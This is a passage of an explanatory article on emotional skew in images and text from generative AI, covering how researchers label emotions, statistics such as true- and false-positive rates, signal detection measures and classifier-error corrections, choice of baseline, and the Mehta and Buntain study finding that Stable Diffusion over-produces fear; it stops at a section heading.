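# Emotional bias in generative AI, and whether emotion belongs in fairness research

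## Emotion in generated images and text, and what "bias" means

Generative AI systems produce images and text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Their outputs usually have an emotional tone, which can lean in a direction that has no basis in the prompt. Researchers measure this by comparing the emotions in the outputs with a baseline distribution they have chosen, often the emotions in the prompts. A systematic difference between the two is emotional skew. Emotional bias is emotional skew that somebody judges to be a fault, so people who agree on the measurement can still disagree about whether it shows bias.

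Around the time of DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, a Twitter user gave an image generator the prompt "Woman laughing with salad", a cliché of stock photography. Creative Bloq's *We've found it* introduced the resulting pictures as "a brand new genre of horror". They show that an innocuous prompt can produce a menacing image. But people share such pictures because they are alarming, so a handful of them cannot show how often generators do this.

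Newer systems have also produced images with moods that the user didn't supply. For Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, a writer uploaded a plain white image to ChatGPT and asked for a restoration, a strange request since there was nothing to restore. The results were weird and sometimes disgusting. Google's Gemini returned the white image unchanged, but when the writer attached no image, it produced scenes of its own, most of them fairly harmless and one too disturbing to publish.

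### Expressed and evoked emotion

*EmoGenie* (Xing, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two emotions that could be attributed to an image: expressed emotion, which a person in the image appears to feel, and evoked emotion, which a viewer feels in response. The two can conflict. In a picture of a laughing villain, for example, the face expresses joy but the scene evokes fear. The same distinction applies to text. A chatbot that answers news of a death with chirpy encouragement expresses cheerfulness and may well evoke anger.

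Xing and colleagues wrote 800 prompts, half asking for a person visibly feeling an emotion and half describing a scene meant to evoke one in the viewer. They ran the prompts through eight image generators and had 15 people annotate each of the 6,400 images. An image counted as a success if the intended emotion got the most votes or tied for the most. Stable Diffusion 3, an open model from 2024, succeeded with none of the images that called for a frightened person, but with 56% of the scenes meant to evoke fear. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 showed the opposite gap for anger, succeeding with 60% of the images that called for an angry person but only 22% of the scenes meant to make the viewer angry.

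So a claim that a generator "over-produces fear" is incomplete until we know whose fear it is. Most of the *EmoGenie* prompts also request a particular emotion, so the scores mainly measure whether generators produce the requested emotion and are less informative about emotion that nobody requested. The exception is a set of prompts for people with neutral expressions. Annotators agreed that the expression was neutral in 73% of the images from PixArt-Σ, another 2024 model, and in all of those from GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0, both released in 2026. On that narrow task, the newest generators add no visible emotion, but this result doesn't show how a whole scene affects a viewer.

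### Categories and dimensions

Researchers need a vocabulary to count emotions, and one option is a short list of categories. The psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and datasets of faces often add "neutral" as a seventh label. In 2005, Joseph Mikels and colleagues proposed a different list, which is now common in research on the emotions images evoke. It has four positive emotions (amusement, awe, contentment and excitement) and four negative ones (anger, disgust, fear and sadness).

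The choice of list affects the data. Ekman's has only one plainly positive entry, so it cannot be used to distinguish a serene picture from a funny one. Mikels's has no neutral entry, so an annotator or program restricted to its eight words must assign an emotion even to a photograph of a parking meter. The data can then show emotion where the picture has none.

Psychologists also dispute whether basic emotions are universal. Ekman and Wallace Friesen argued in 1971, in *Constants across cultures in the face and emotion*, that people in very different cultures match the same faces to the same emotions. Critics such as James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett reply that the matching depends heavily on how experimenters pose the question, and that the link between facial expressions and feelings varies with culture and situation. Researchers can count emotion labels without settling this dispute,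 but it limits what the counts mean, because a "fear" label in a dataset means that one group of annotators chose that word from one list.

The other approach, instead of using a list, places each emotion on a plane according to its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how activating it is). Contentment is pleasant and calm, excitement is pleasant and activating, and sadness is unpleasant and usually low in energy. *EPIG* (2026), a method for making images with a chosen mood, defines the ends of its arousal scale with two short descriptions, one of a calm, sleepy scene and the other of an intense, exciting one. The plane captures gradations that a list misses, but it puts fear and anger in the same unpleasant, high-energy corner. Some researchers therefore add a third dimension, dominance, for how much control the person feels. Xing and colleagues collected ratings of all three for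 their evoked-emotion images, on nine-point scales.

A generator can render the same subject at many points on this plane. *Balancing Emotional Alignment and Semantic Consistency in Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows "a sunny meadow" at five settings, from +3 on both valence and arousal down to −3 on both. In the baseline method it aims to improve, changing the mood also changed the structure of the scene. *EmoFeedback²* (2025) starts from prompts it treats as neutral. One describes a skeleton outdoors in a blue hooded cape, and the skull goes from frightening to amused as the requested valence and arousal rise. Another describes a person on a storefront ledge looking up, whose face goes from grave to laughing while the surrounding city becomes brighter and more colourful.

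The neutral prompt "person sitting on storefront ledge" fits a somber picture and a cheerful one equally well, and the generator has to draw something. A single somber image is therefore not evidence of emotional bias. Showing bias requires a lean toward one emotion that persists across many outputs.

### How generators acquire their habits

Image generators and language models are trained on data, typically an enormous collection of captioned pictures or of text. Earlier machine-learning systems mostly learned to attach labels to inputs. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) explains that generative models learn the structure of the data itself, so that they can produce new samples that resemble it. A language model does this by learning to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Many image generators learn to remove noise from pictures, with the caption as a guide. Any emotional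 associations in the data are among the patterns a model can learn.

A language model extends a prompt one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations. An image generator starts with random noise and refines it in steps into a picture that fits the prompt. Both processes involve chance, so the same prompt can give different results on different runs.

Developers then usually add preference tuning, further training that pushes a model toward outputs that people are predicted to prefer. They show people two outputs for the same prompt and record which one wins. From many such votes they train a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs by predicted human preference. In the commonly used Bradley–Terry form, the chance that output A beats output B depends only on the difference between their scores, r:

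$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance of winning. Finally, the developers adjust the generator so that its outputs earn higher scores.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses preference data from a public leaderboard where visitors vote between images. The data amount to around 5 million votes on images from more than 100 models, gathered between April 2025 and June 2026. The resulting reward model gives each image a single score for visual quality, composition and aesthetics together. The score does not explicitly measure whether the image followed the prompt, so the developers add separate scores for requested content and for unwanted additions.

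Because the formula combines voters' preferences into a single number, it doesn't separate a taste for cheerful pictures from a taste for sharp focus. If voters tend to pick the more cheerful of two pictures, tuning will reward cheerfulness as well as sharpness. Skew can therefore come from the training data or from the votes. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces demographic bias in image generators mainly to the training data, and aesthetic bias to preference tuning.

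### What people mean by emotional bias

Papers on AI and emotion use "emotional bias", or similar phrases, for largely unrelated findings. The main subject here is skew in what generators produce. Given many neutral prompts, a generator with this skew produces pictures or stories that are on the whole more frightening, or more cheerful, than the prompts were. This can happen even if no social group appears in the output, as with a generator that makes only landscapes.

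Other researchers study the emotions that models attach to particular groups. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) tests language models on the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of sentences, on the premise that a model should rate emotion at about the same intensity whatever the race or gender of the person in the sentence. Every model gave slightly higher intensities for women than for men. The models differed on race. One gave higher intensities for European-American people, another gave slightly higher ones for African-American people, and a third rated African-American people higher on anger and fear but lower on joy and sadness. A model could fail this test badly without favoring any emotion overall, because ratings that are too high for one group can offset ratings that are too low for another.

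Another category is errors by systems that read emotion rather than produce it. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, gave language models captions of people in everyday situations and asked which of 26 emotions applied, then changed the gender in the caption to see whether the answer changed. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, identify emotions while simulating people of different backgrounds. Its largest version was less accurate in the persona of a woman, a Black person, or someone with low income or little education. In the persona of a physically disabled person, it labelled 26.5% of all emotions as frustration. Errors like these also vary by group, so the categories partly overlap.

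Errors in reading emotion matter to the study of generators because researchers can't inspect a hundred thousand images by hand. They rely instead on an emotion classifier, a model that assigns emotion labels or scores to an image or a text. If the classifier assigns fear too often, a generator with no bias toward fear will appear to have one. This is a concern even with strong models. Xing and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on multiple-choice questions about single images of people expressing emotion, covering both the emotion and the look of the picture. It answered 56% correctly, where guessing would have scored 36%.

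### From groups to emotions

Research on bias in AI has mostly concerned demographic bias, meaning systematic differences in how a system depicts or serves groups defined by traits such as gender, race or age. An image generator that draws nearly every engineer as a man is a familiar example. Klenk describes the concern as partly about how outputs represent groups and partly about how those representations influence later decisions. Generative models may repeat or amplify the social stereotypes in their training data. Guo and colleagues observe that existing bias benchmarks for image generators deal mainly with demographics.

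Emotional skew does not fit this picture well, because it is hard to name a group that a gloomy painting of a lighthouse has wronged. Some skew is also appropriate. A tool for making horror posters should be skewed toward fear relative to ordinary photography. Klenk argues that the general ethical task is to distinguish biases that support valuable practices, such as creativity and style, from those that perpetuate injustice, and does not think developers should try to remove all bias. A skew toward fear that no user requested may fit neither category and could simply be a failure to follow instructions.

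Complaints about unrequested mood in generated images came before the idea of treating it as a form of bias. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) recounts pilot experiments in which an early image model responded to prompts such as "girl in the style of Tumblr" with images reminiscent of pornography and self-harm, and suggests that biases in Internet data were the likely cause. *RePrompt* (2023) proposed the name "emotion valence sensitivity" for an emotion-related bias in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP's scores for emotional fit agreed with human perception for negative emotions but not for positive ones. This is evidence that CLIP registers emotion unevenly, but it does not show that image generators make gloomy pictures.

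In work first posted in November 2024 and later revised, Mehta and Buntain compared the emotions in text prompts with those that the resulting images evoke. They reported that the images leaned toward fear whatever the prompt, and called for emotional bias to become an important dimension of research on bias in generative models. Whether a skew that singles out no group belongs in fairness research is still open to dispute, as is the direction in which generators lean. Guo and colleagues found that a heavily preference-tuned image model rendered happy faces on request but usually failed at sad, angry or fearful ones. However, their test scored the expression on a face, while Mehta and Buntain's concerned the viewer's response.

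## How emotional skew is measured

To measure emotional skew, researchers label the emotion in each prompt, label the emotion in the image or text generated from it, and compare the two sets of labels. *Generating Fearful Images* (Mehta and Buntain, 2024) applied this method to prompts that real users had written for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The result depends on who or what assigns the labels, which statistic the researchers compute, and what they take as the normal amount of each emotion.

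### Assigning the labels

The most direct way to find out what emotion people see in an image is to ask them. For *Evaluating the alignment of AI with human emotions* (2025), Lomas, van der Maden and colleagues had 24 people rate 240 images from three generators. Each image came from a prompt for a person or a robot expressing one of ten emotions, such as gratitude or resentment, and the raters scored how well it matched that emotion from 0 to 10. Individual raters' scores had a mean correlation of 0.79 with the average scores, but one rater's correlation was only 0.49. Single ratings are therefore noisy, and averaging over many people costs money. At this study's pay rate, 24 ratings of one image cost about 55 pence, so 10,000 images would cost about £5,500.

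The question that raters answer also limits what they can report. Lomas and colleagues told raters the intended emotion and asked how well the image fit it. A rater who gives an image a low score for "gratitude" can't add that it is frightening. Annotators were similarly limited in EmoSet, a collection of 118,102 images with emotion labels. Mehta and Buntain explain that software first gave each image one of Mikels's eight emotions based on search keywords, and human annotators then only confirmed or rejected that label. An annotator can honestly confirm "awe" for a picture that mostly evokes contentment, and one EmoSet image of a stretching cat is labeled "anger".

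Emotion classifiers learn from collections like this one and can pick up the mistakes in them. Mehta and Buntain compared several automatic methods on EmoSet using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed emotions and false ones. Three classifiers they had trained on EmoSet scored between 0.67 and 0.73. Three older general-purpose models that handle both images and text, but had not been trained on EmoSet, scored between 0.17 and 0.32. Turning the images into captions and classifying the captions did worse still, scoring between 0.12 and 0.22. The trained classifiers were tested on the same kind of images and labels they had learned from, which gave them an advantage, so they could score lower on generated art.

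EmoSet, like Mikels's list, has no neutral label, but the text classifiers that Mehta and Buntain used for the prompts can assign several emotions at once or give every emotion a low score. As a result, an unemotional prompt and an equally unemotional picture can appear to differ in emotion.

Current multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can also act as raters. They need no special training and can describe a mood in free text. But they make many errors, as GPT-5.5 did on the *EmoGenie* questions, and these may be hard to notice. If a rater and a generator learned from similar data, the rater may treat a gloomy default as neutral, and the measurement will then miss the skew.

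A much simpler option for text is to count words. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2019) uses a list of positive and negative opinion words. A text with *p* positive words and *n* negative ones scores *p*/(*p* + *n*), or 0.5 if it has neither. On a standard sentiment test, this method was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for a trained classifier. Its scores also correlated less strongly with human ratings of 100 generated sentences (0.67 against 0.79).

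Word lists fail in predictable ways. A long story with one positive opinion word and no negative ones gets a perfect score, and "not a disaster" counts as negative. Huang and colleagues still included a word list because it contains no names, countries or occupations, so it cannot lower a sentence's score merely for mentioning one. They used three sentiment measures, which reduces the risk that a finding reflects the quirks of one measure.

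Finally, prompts and outputs need the same set of emotion labels. Mehta and Buntain took their text labels from a list of 27 emotions and their image labels from Mikels's eight, so they merged both into Ekman's six. In the merged set, awe, curiosity and confusion count as surprise, and amusement, contentment and excitement count as joy. A serene picture generated from a funny prompt would therefore not count as an error.

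### From groups of people to emotions

The formulas for comparing the labels come from research on discrimination. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, considered predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Let *Y* = 1 if the applicant would in fact repay, *Ŷ* = 1 if the lender's model predicts repayment, and *A* be the applicant's group, 0 or 1. Equal opportunity requires

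$$\Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

In words, people who would repay must have the same chance of a favorable prediction whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would not repay:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The two groups then have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. Hardt and colleagues contrast this with demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate in both groups. A perfectly accurate model always satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity if the groups repay at different rates.

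Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, applied the idea to what a text is about. Their model flagged toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, and early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the model had learned to associate the word with toxicity. On their definition, a model has unintended bias if it performs better for comments with some identity terms than for comments with others. They measure the spread of errors over a set of terms *T* by

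$$\sum_{t \in T} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate on the whole test set and FPR with the subscript *t* is the rate for comments containing term *t*. They compute a matching sum for false negatives. Dixon and colleagues keep unintended bias separate from unfairness, which for them depends on how somebody uses the model.

Mehta and Buntain take over this definition and put emotions in place of identity terms. For each emotion *e*, let *Y* with the subscript *e* be 1 if the prompt carries the emotion, and *Ŷ* with the same subscript be 1 if the output carries it:

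$$\text{TPR}_e = \Pr(\hat Y_e=1 \mid Y_e=1), \qquad \text{FPR}_e = \Pr(\hat Y_e=1 \mid Y_e=0)$$

Under one definition, a generator is biased toward an emotion if its true-positive and false-positive rates are both higher for that emotion than for others. A generator that performed better on the emotion would instead have a high true-positive rate and a low false-positive rate. A generator that made every picture frightening would have a true-positive rate of 1 for fear, but it would be useless for most prompts, and only the false-positive rate would reveal the problem.

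The substitution also makes the rates depend on one another if each image gets a single label. Hardt and colleagues compare two groups of people facing the same decision, and a lender can approve more people in one group without approving fewer in the other. But an image labelled "fear" cannot also count toward joy, so a higher rate for fear means lower rates for the other emotions overall.

Equal rates don't guarantee quality in either setting. Hardt and colleagues point out that a model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds. Likewise, a generator whose outputs were spread evenly over six emotions, whatever the prompt, would pass a test of equal rates, because both rates would be one-sixth for every emotion.

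### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 prompts include 100 fearful ones, and that a generator has a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4 for fear. These rates are round numbers, close to those that Mehta and Buntain report for Stable Diffusion. The counts are then:

| | Image evokes fear | Image does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful prompt | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Other prompt | 360 | 540 | 900 |
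| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Fear appears in 10% of the prompts and 42% of the images. Of the 420 fearful images, 360 (86%) came from prompts that were not fearful.

It's easy to confuse that 86% with the false-positive rate of 40%. Mehta and Buntain do so when they write that, if an image evokes fear, there is nearly a 40% chance that fear was not dominant in the prompt. The false-positive rate starts from the 900 prompts without fear and asks how many produced fearful images. Their sentence starts from the 420 fearful images and asks how many had prompts without fear. If π is the share of prompts that are fearful, the answer to that question is

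$$\Pr(Y=0 \mid \hat Y=1) = \frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}{\text{TPR}\,\pi + \text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}$$

With π = 0.1 this gives 0.86. If half of the prompts had been fearful, the same generator would have made 300 fearful images from fearful prompts and 200 from the rest, a share of 0.40. So the share depends heavily on the mix of prompts. When fearful prompts are rare, the mistaken reading understates how much of the fear in the images was absent from the prompts.

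### Separating threshold from sensitivity

Psychologists have long had to separate a tendency to say "yes" from an ability to tell things apart. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test that mixes old and new faces. One person recognizes 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. Another recognizes 98% of the old faces but mistakes 50% of the new ones for old. According to signal detection theory, the two remember equally well and differ only in how readily they say "old", even though the more cautious person averages 84% correct across old and new faces and the other averages 74%.

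The theory assumes that each face produces a feeling of familiarity, which varies randomly, and that people say "old" when it passes a threshold. For a generator, the analogous picture is that each prompt pushes the output some distance toward fear, and the image evokes fear if it passes a certain point. Two numbers summarize the pair of rates, with formulas from Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*:

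$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{FPR})]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how closely the output follows the prompt. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two distributions. The generator produces the emotion readily when *c* is negative and rarely when it is positive. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for *c*, which reverses the meaning of the sign.

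| Case | TPR | FPR | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, from the worked example | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Another emotion | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Any of six emotions, if the generator ignores prompts and uses them equally | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.97 |

The criterion for fear is exactly 0, which in a memory test would mean no bias, so "bias toward fear" has to mean that the threshold for fear is lower than the threshold for other emotions. Here it is far lower than the other emotion's threshold of 1.24. The generator also follows prompts less well for fear, with a *d′* of 0.51 against 0.80 for the other emotion. Fear's higher true-positive rate comes from how often the generator produces fear, and is weak evidence of skill at producing it on request.

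The bottom row of the table suggests that 0.97 is a better reference point for *c* than 0. When six emotions share the outputs equally, each appears in a sixth of them, and *c* is 0.97 for all six. The threshold for fear is below that figure, and the threshold for the other emotion is slightly above it.

These measures depend on assumptions that may not hold for generators. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, *d′* is free of response bias only if both distributions are normal and have the same spread, and a single pair of rates is not enough to test that. A six-way choice of label also differs from a yes-or-no decision. In addition, *z* is infinite when a rate is 0 or 1, which can easily happen with a rare emotion. One common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total each is divided by. If none of eight disgusting prompts yields a disgusting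 image, the adjusted rate is 0.5/9, or about 0.06.

### Comparing whole distributions

Researchers may want one number for all emotions together. If *P*(*e*) is the share of the baseline with emotion *e* and *Q*(*e*) is the share of the outputs, the total variation distance is

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_e |P(e) - Q(e)|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have no emotion in common. In the worked example, which uses only the labels "fear" and "not fear", it is 0.32, the difference between 10% and 42%.

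Errors that cancel out don't show up in a total. If the generator made exactly 100 fearful images, all from the wrong prompts, the total variation distance would be 0. But the true-positive rate would also be 0, and 11% of the other prompts would have produced unrequested fear. The distance also has no sign, so a generator skewed toward joy can have the same distance as one skewed toward fear.

Total variation treats fear as no closer to anger than to joy. When labels are numbers, such as valence or sentiment scores, the Wasserstein distance takes the gaps between them into account. It is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every baseline text scores 0.5 and every output scores 0.6, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, while total variation is 1, its maximum.

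Huang and colleagues used this distance to compare pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 about a friend who is an accountant. The continuations about the baker were more positive, and the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of sentiment scores was 0.13. Writing *x* for the original prompt, *x̃* for the altered one and *S* for the sentiment score of a continuation, between 0 and 1, they compute

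$$W_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim U[0,1]}\,\big|\Pr(S(x)>\tau) - \Pr(S(\tilde x)>\tau)\big|$$

For any cut-off τ, we can compare the share of each set of continuations that scores above it. The distance is the difference between those two shares, averaged over all cut-offs. The formula extends demographic parity from a single yes-or-no decision to a range of scores. It does not require a correct answer about how cheerful a sentence should be, which usually does not exist.

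The full test used ten sentence templates for each kind of detail and filled them with 10 countries, 29 occupations or 34 first names. Huang and colleagues call a model counterfactually fair for sentiment if the distance stays below a set limit for every substitution. The user of the test chooses that limit.

The test detects sentiment that varies with the person or place in the prompt, but it misses a skew that is the same for everyone. A model that wrote equally gloomy sentences about bakers and accountants would pass. To measure emotional skew with the same formula, researchers can replace the scores for the altered prompt with scores from a baseline, such as human-written continuations of the same prompts.

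### Correcting for the classifier's errors

All these statistics take the labels as correct. Medical researchers met the same problem with screening tests, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, described the adjustment. Suppose that a share θ of a set of images really evokes fear. The classifier catches some of them and wrongly flags some of the rest, so the observed share is

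$$p = \text{TPR}_c\,\theta + \text{FPR}_c\,(1-\theta)$$

The subscript *c* marks the error rates of the classifier, as opposed to those of the generator. Solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}_c}{\text{TPR}_c - \text{FPR}_c}$$

In the worked example, images from 40% of the prompts without fear appeared to evoke it. Let the classifier's true-positive rate be 0.6. The corrected figure then depends on how often the classifier sees fear that isn't there:

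| Classifier's false-positive rate | Corrected share of fearful images | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 to 0.48 |

For fearful prompts, the same correction raises the share of fearful images from the 60% the classifier flagged to 100% in all three rows. In the bottom row, every fearful prompt leads to a fearful image and no other prompt does, so the whole apparent skew comes from the classifier. In the top row, the correction makes the skew larger because the classifier misses many images that evoke fear. Mehta and Buntain's classifier had average false-positive rates below 0.2 on a separate set of photographs, which would favor the top row if the rates are similar for generated images.

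The intervals in the table come from a variance formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper on language models that grade other models' answers. With so many generated images that their own sampling error is negligible, the formula becomes

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}_c(1-\text{TPR}_c)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}_c(1-\text{FPR}_c)}{m_0}}{(\text{TPR}_c-\text{FPR}_c)^2}$$

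People must label some images to establish the classifier's error rates. The table assumes that they judged 100 images fearful (*m*₁) and 100 not fearful (*m*₀). For the middle row, narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 4,100 human-labelled images. This takes so many images because the denominator gets close to zero as the classifier's two rates approach each other, which turns small errors in the inputs into large errors in the answer. Lee and colleagues reduce the amount of labelling by starting with a small pilot sample and then collecting more of whichever kind of example contributes most to the uncertainty.

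Every version of the correction assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on the new examples as on the human-labelled ones. According to *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021), examples of a given class must look alike in both sets, though the class may be more common in one set than the other. When this holds, the correction works well even if the mix of classes changes. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) found that the error of adjusted estimates stayed fairly stable as the shares of positive, neutral and negative tweets shifted. An estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, and researchers usually clip it to the nearest limit. If the classifier had flagged 10% of images and its false-positive rate were 15%, the formula would give a negative share of fearful images. Such a result may be due to chance, or it may be a sign that the error rates do not apply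 to the new images.

A classifier's error rates can easily differ between generators. One generator may favor dark oil paintings and another bright photographs, and a classifier that associates darkness with fear will wrongly label more of the paintings as fearful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a similar problem with a judge scoring two language models' answers to biology questions. The gap between the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the weaker model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before using the same rates for all of them. For emotion, that means having people label a sample of images from every generator in the comparison.

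Errors in the prompt labels also need attention. If 90 of the 900 prompts labelled "not fearful" were actually fearful, a perfect generator would show a false-positive rate of 10%. Correcting the image labels would not fix this error.

### Choosing a baseline

Even perfect labels can only show how the outputs differ from some baseline. The generator whose images evoke fear 42% of the time can be compared with four baselines. The share for the prompts comes from the worked example, and the other baseline shares are invented.

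| Baseline | Share with fear | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | 10% | +32 |
| The training images | 45% | −3 |
| Pictures that human illustrators made from the same prompts | 30% | +12 |
| What the users wanted | 40% | +2 |

The same images show a large excess of fear, a small shortage, a moderate excess, or almost no skew.

Mehta and Buntain used the prompts as the baseline, on the view that the emotions in the images should ideally have the same distribution as those in the text. This baseline is practical because every image has a prompt. But words and pictures convey emotion differently. The prompt "An empty hospital corridor at night" contains no emotional word, and a text classifier may well detect no emotion in it, yet almost any faithful picture of the scene will be unsettling. Comparing the image with its prompt then attributes to the generator a mood that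 comes from the subject.

A baseline of human artists' work from the same prompts would allow for this, since the artists must also turn the corridor into a picture. But horror illustrators and stock photographers would give very different baselines, and choosing between them means deciding what the generator is for.

Comparing generated images with the training data shows only whether the generator amplified the emotions in that data or reproduced them. A gap near zero would help explain where fear in the generated images came from, but a user who asked for a picture of a garden still wouldn't want a frightening one. Also, because training images aren't matched one-to-one with prompts, researchers can compare the overall distributions of emotion but can't compute true-positive and false-positive rates.

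Of the four, the user's intention is closest to what an individual user cares about. In the table, it differs sharply from the prompts because many of the imaginary users are designing a horror game and write "abandoned house, wide shot" expecting the image to frighten people. Lomas and colleagues avoided guessing by naming the emotion in every prompt. Most real prompts don't name one, so researchers would have to ask users what they wanted, and some users will have had no mood in mind until they saw the picture.

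## Evidence that image generators over-produce fear

The main evidence that image generators lean toward fear comes from a single study, which first appeared in November 2024 as Mehta and Buntain's *Emotional Images*. The latest version, *Generating Fearful Images*, adds a test of OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-1.5, but the study still mainly compares 10,000 prompts with the images that an early version of Stable Diffusion made from them.

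### How the study worked

The pairs come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 14 million images and 1.8 million different prompts. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) gathered them from the official Stable Diffusion server on the chat platform Discord, where users typed prompts and a bot replied with pictures. It is a strength that people wrote these prompts for their own purposes, because an experimenter who writes the prompts can easily word them to produce the expected result.

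Mehta and Buntain labelled the images with a vision transformer, a neural network that processes a picture as a grid of small patches. It was the best of the classifiers they had trained on EmoSet, with an F1 score of 0.73.

In *EmoSet*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe the dataset used to train that classifier to recognize fear. For the keyword labels, they searched four websites with 810 emotion words and collected millions of pictures. Ten annotators then checked each label, and the researchers kept a picture only if more than seven confirmed it. The researchers chose their 60 annotators partly by an empathy test, to make sure they were sensitive to emotions.

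The 27 text labels that Mehta and Buntain used for the prompts come from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that Google researchers had annotated. Merging the text and image labels into Ekman's six treats the emotions unequally, as the EmoSet counts show:

| Merged emotion | EmoSet labels it covers | Share of EmoSet | Share if a classifier used all eight labels equally |
|---|---|---|---|
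| Joy | Amusement, contentment, excitement | 47% | 37.5% |
| Surprise | Awe | 13% | 12.5% |
| Fear | Fear | 11% | 12.5% |
| Sadness | Sadness | 11% | 12.5% |
| Anger | Anger | 9% | 12.5% |
| Disgust | Disgust | 9% | 12.5% |

Finally, the researchers computed true-positive and false-positive rates for each emotion and estimated the uncertainty with 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Each resample is the same size as the original sample and is drawn from it at random, with some pairs repeated and others left out. If the rates barely change across resamples, they don't depend much on which pairs happened to be in the original sample.

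### What they found

Fear had the highest true-positive rate, about 0.6, and also the highest false-positive rate, near 0.4. Joy came second. The classifier therefore labeled between 40% and 60% of the images as fear, whatever the mix of prompts, though fear makes up only 11% of its training images.

The way the labels were merged is unlikely to explain that gap. Joy covers three of the eight image labels and fear only one, so a classifier that picked labels at random would report joy three times as often as fear. Because the merging favors joy, the main result is more impressive, and joy's second place is weak evidence of a skew toward joy.

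Mehta and Buntain's correlations between the emotions in the prompts and those in the images never exceeded 0.06, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. A correlation this low can mean that the prompt's emotion hardly influences the picture's, but correlations also shrink when an emotion is rare. With yes-or-no labels and the reported rates for fear, the correlation would be about 0.12 if a tenth of the prompts were fearful and about 0.06 if only one in fifty were, even though in both cases a fearful prompt is one and a half times as likely as any other to give a fearful image. The low figure is therefore compatible with a generator that responds weakly to fearful prompts.

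Maryland Today's *How Images Reflect AI's Dark 'Spiral'*, an account of the earlier version from Buntain's university, states the finding more strongly, reporting that images tend to evoke fear as the dominant emotion even when the prompts lean toward joy or excitement. The false-positive rate for fear isn't enough to establish that, because it pools joyful prompts with sad, angry and unemotional ones. For example, the pooled rate could be 0.4 if joyful prompts produced fearful images 20% of the time and sad prompts did so 60% of the time. This problem is separate from the paper's own misreading of the rate.

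The bootstrap intervals may also be too narrow. In *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) counted about 10,000 users in DiffusionDB. Half had entered at least 54 prompts, and one had entered 5,630. Prompts by the same person tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 pairs contain less independent information than they would if each came from a different person. A bootstrap that draws pairs one at a time ignores this and understates the uncertainty. But the rates are so far apart that sampling error is a much smaller concern than errors in the labels.

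### The authors' checks

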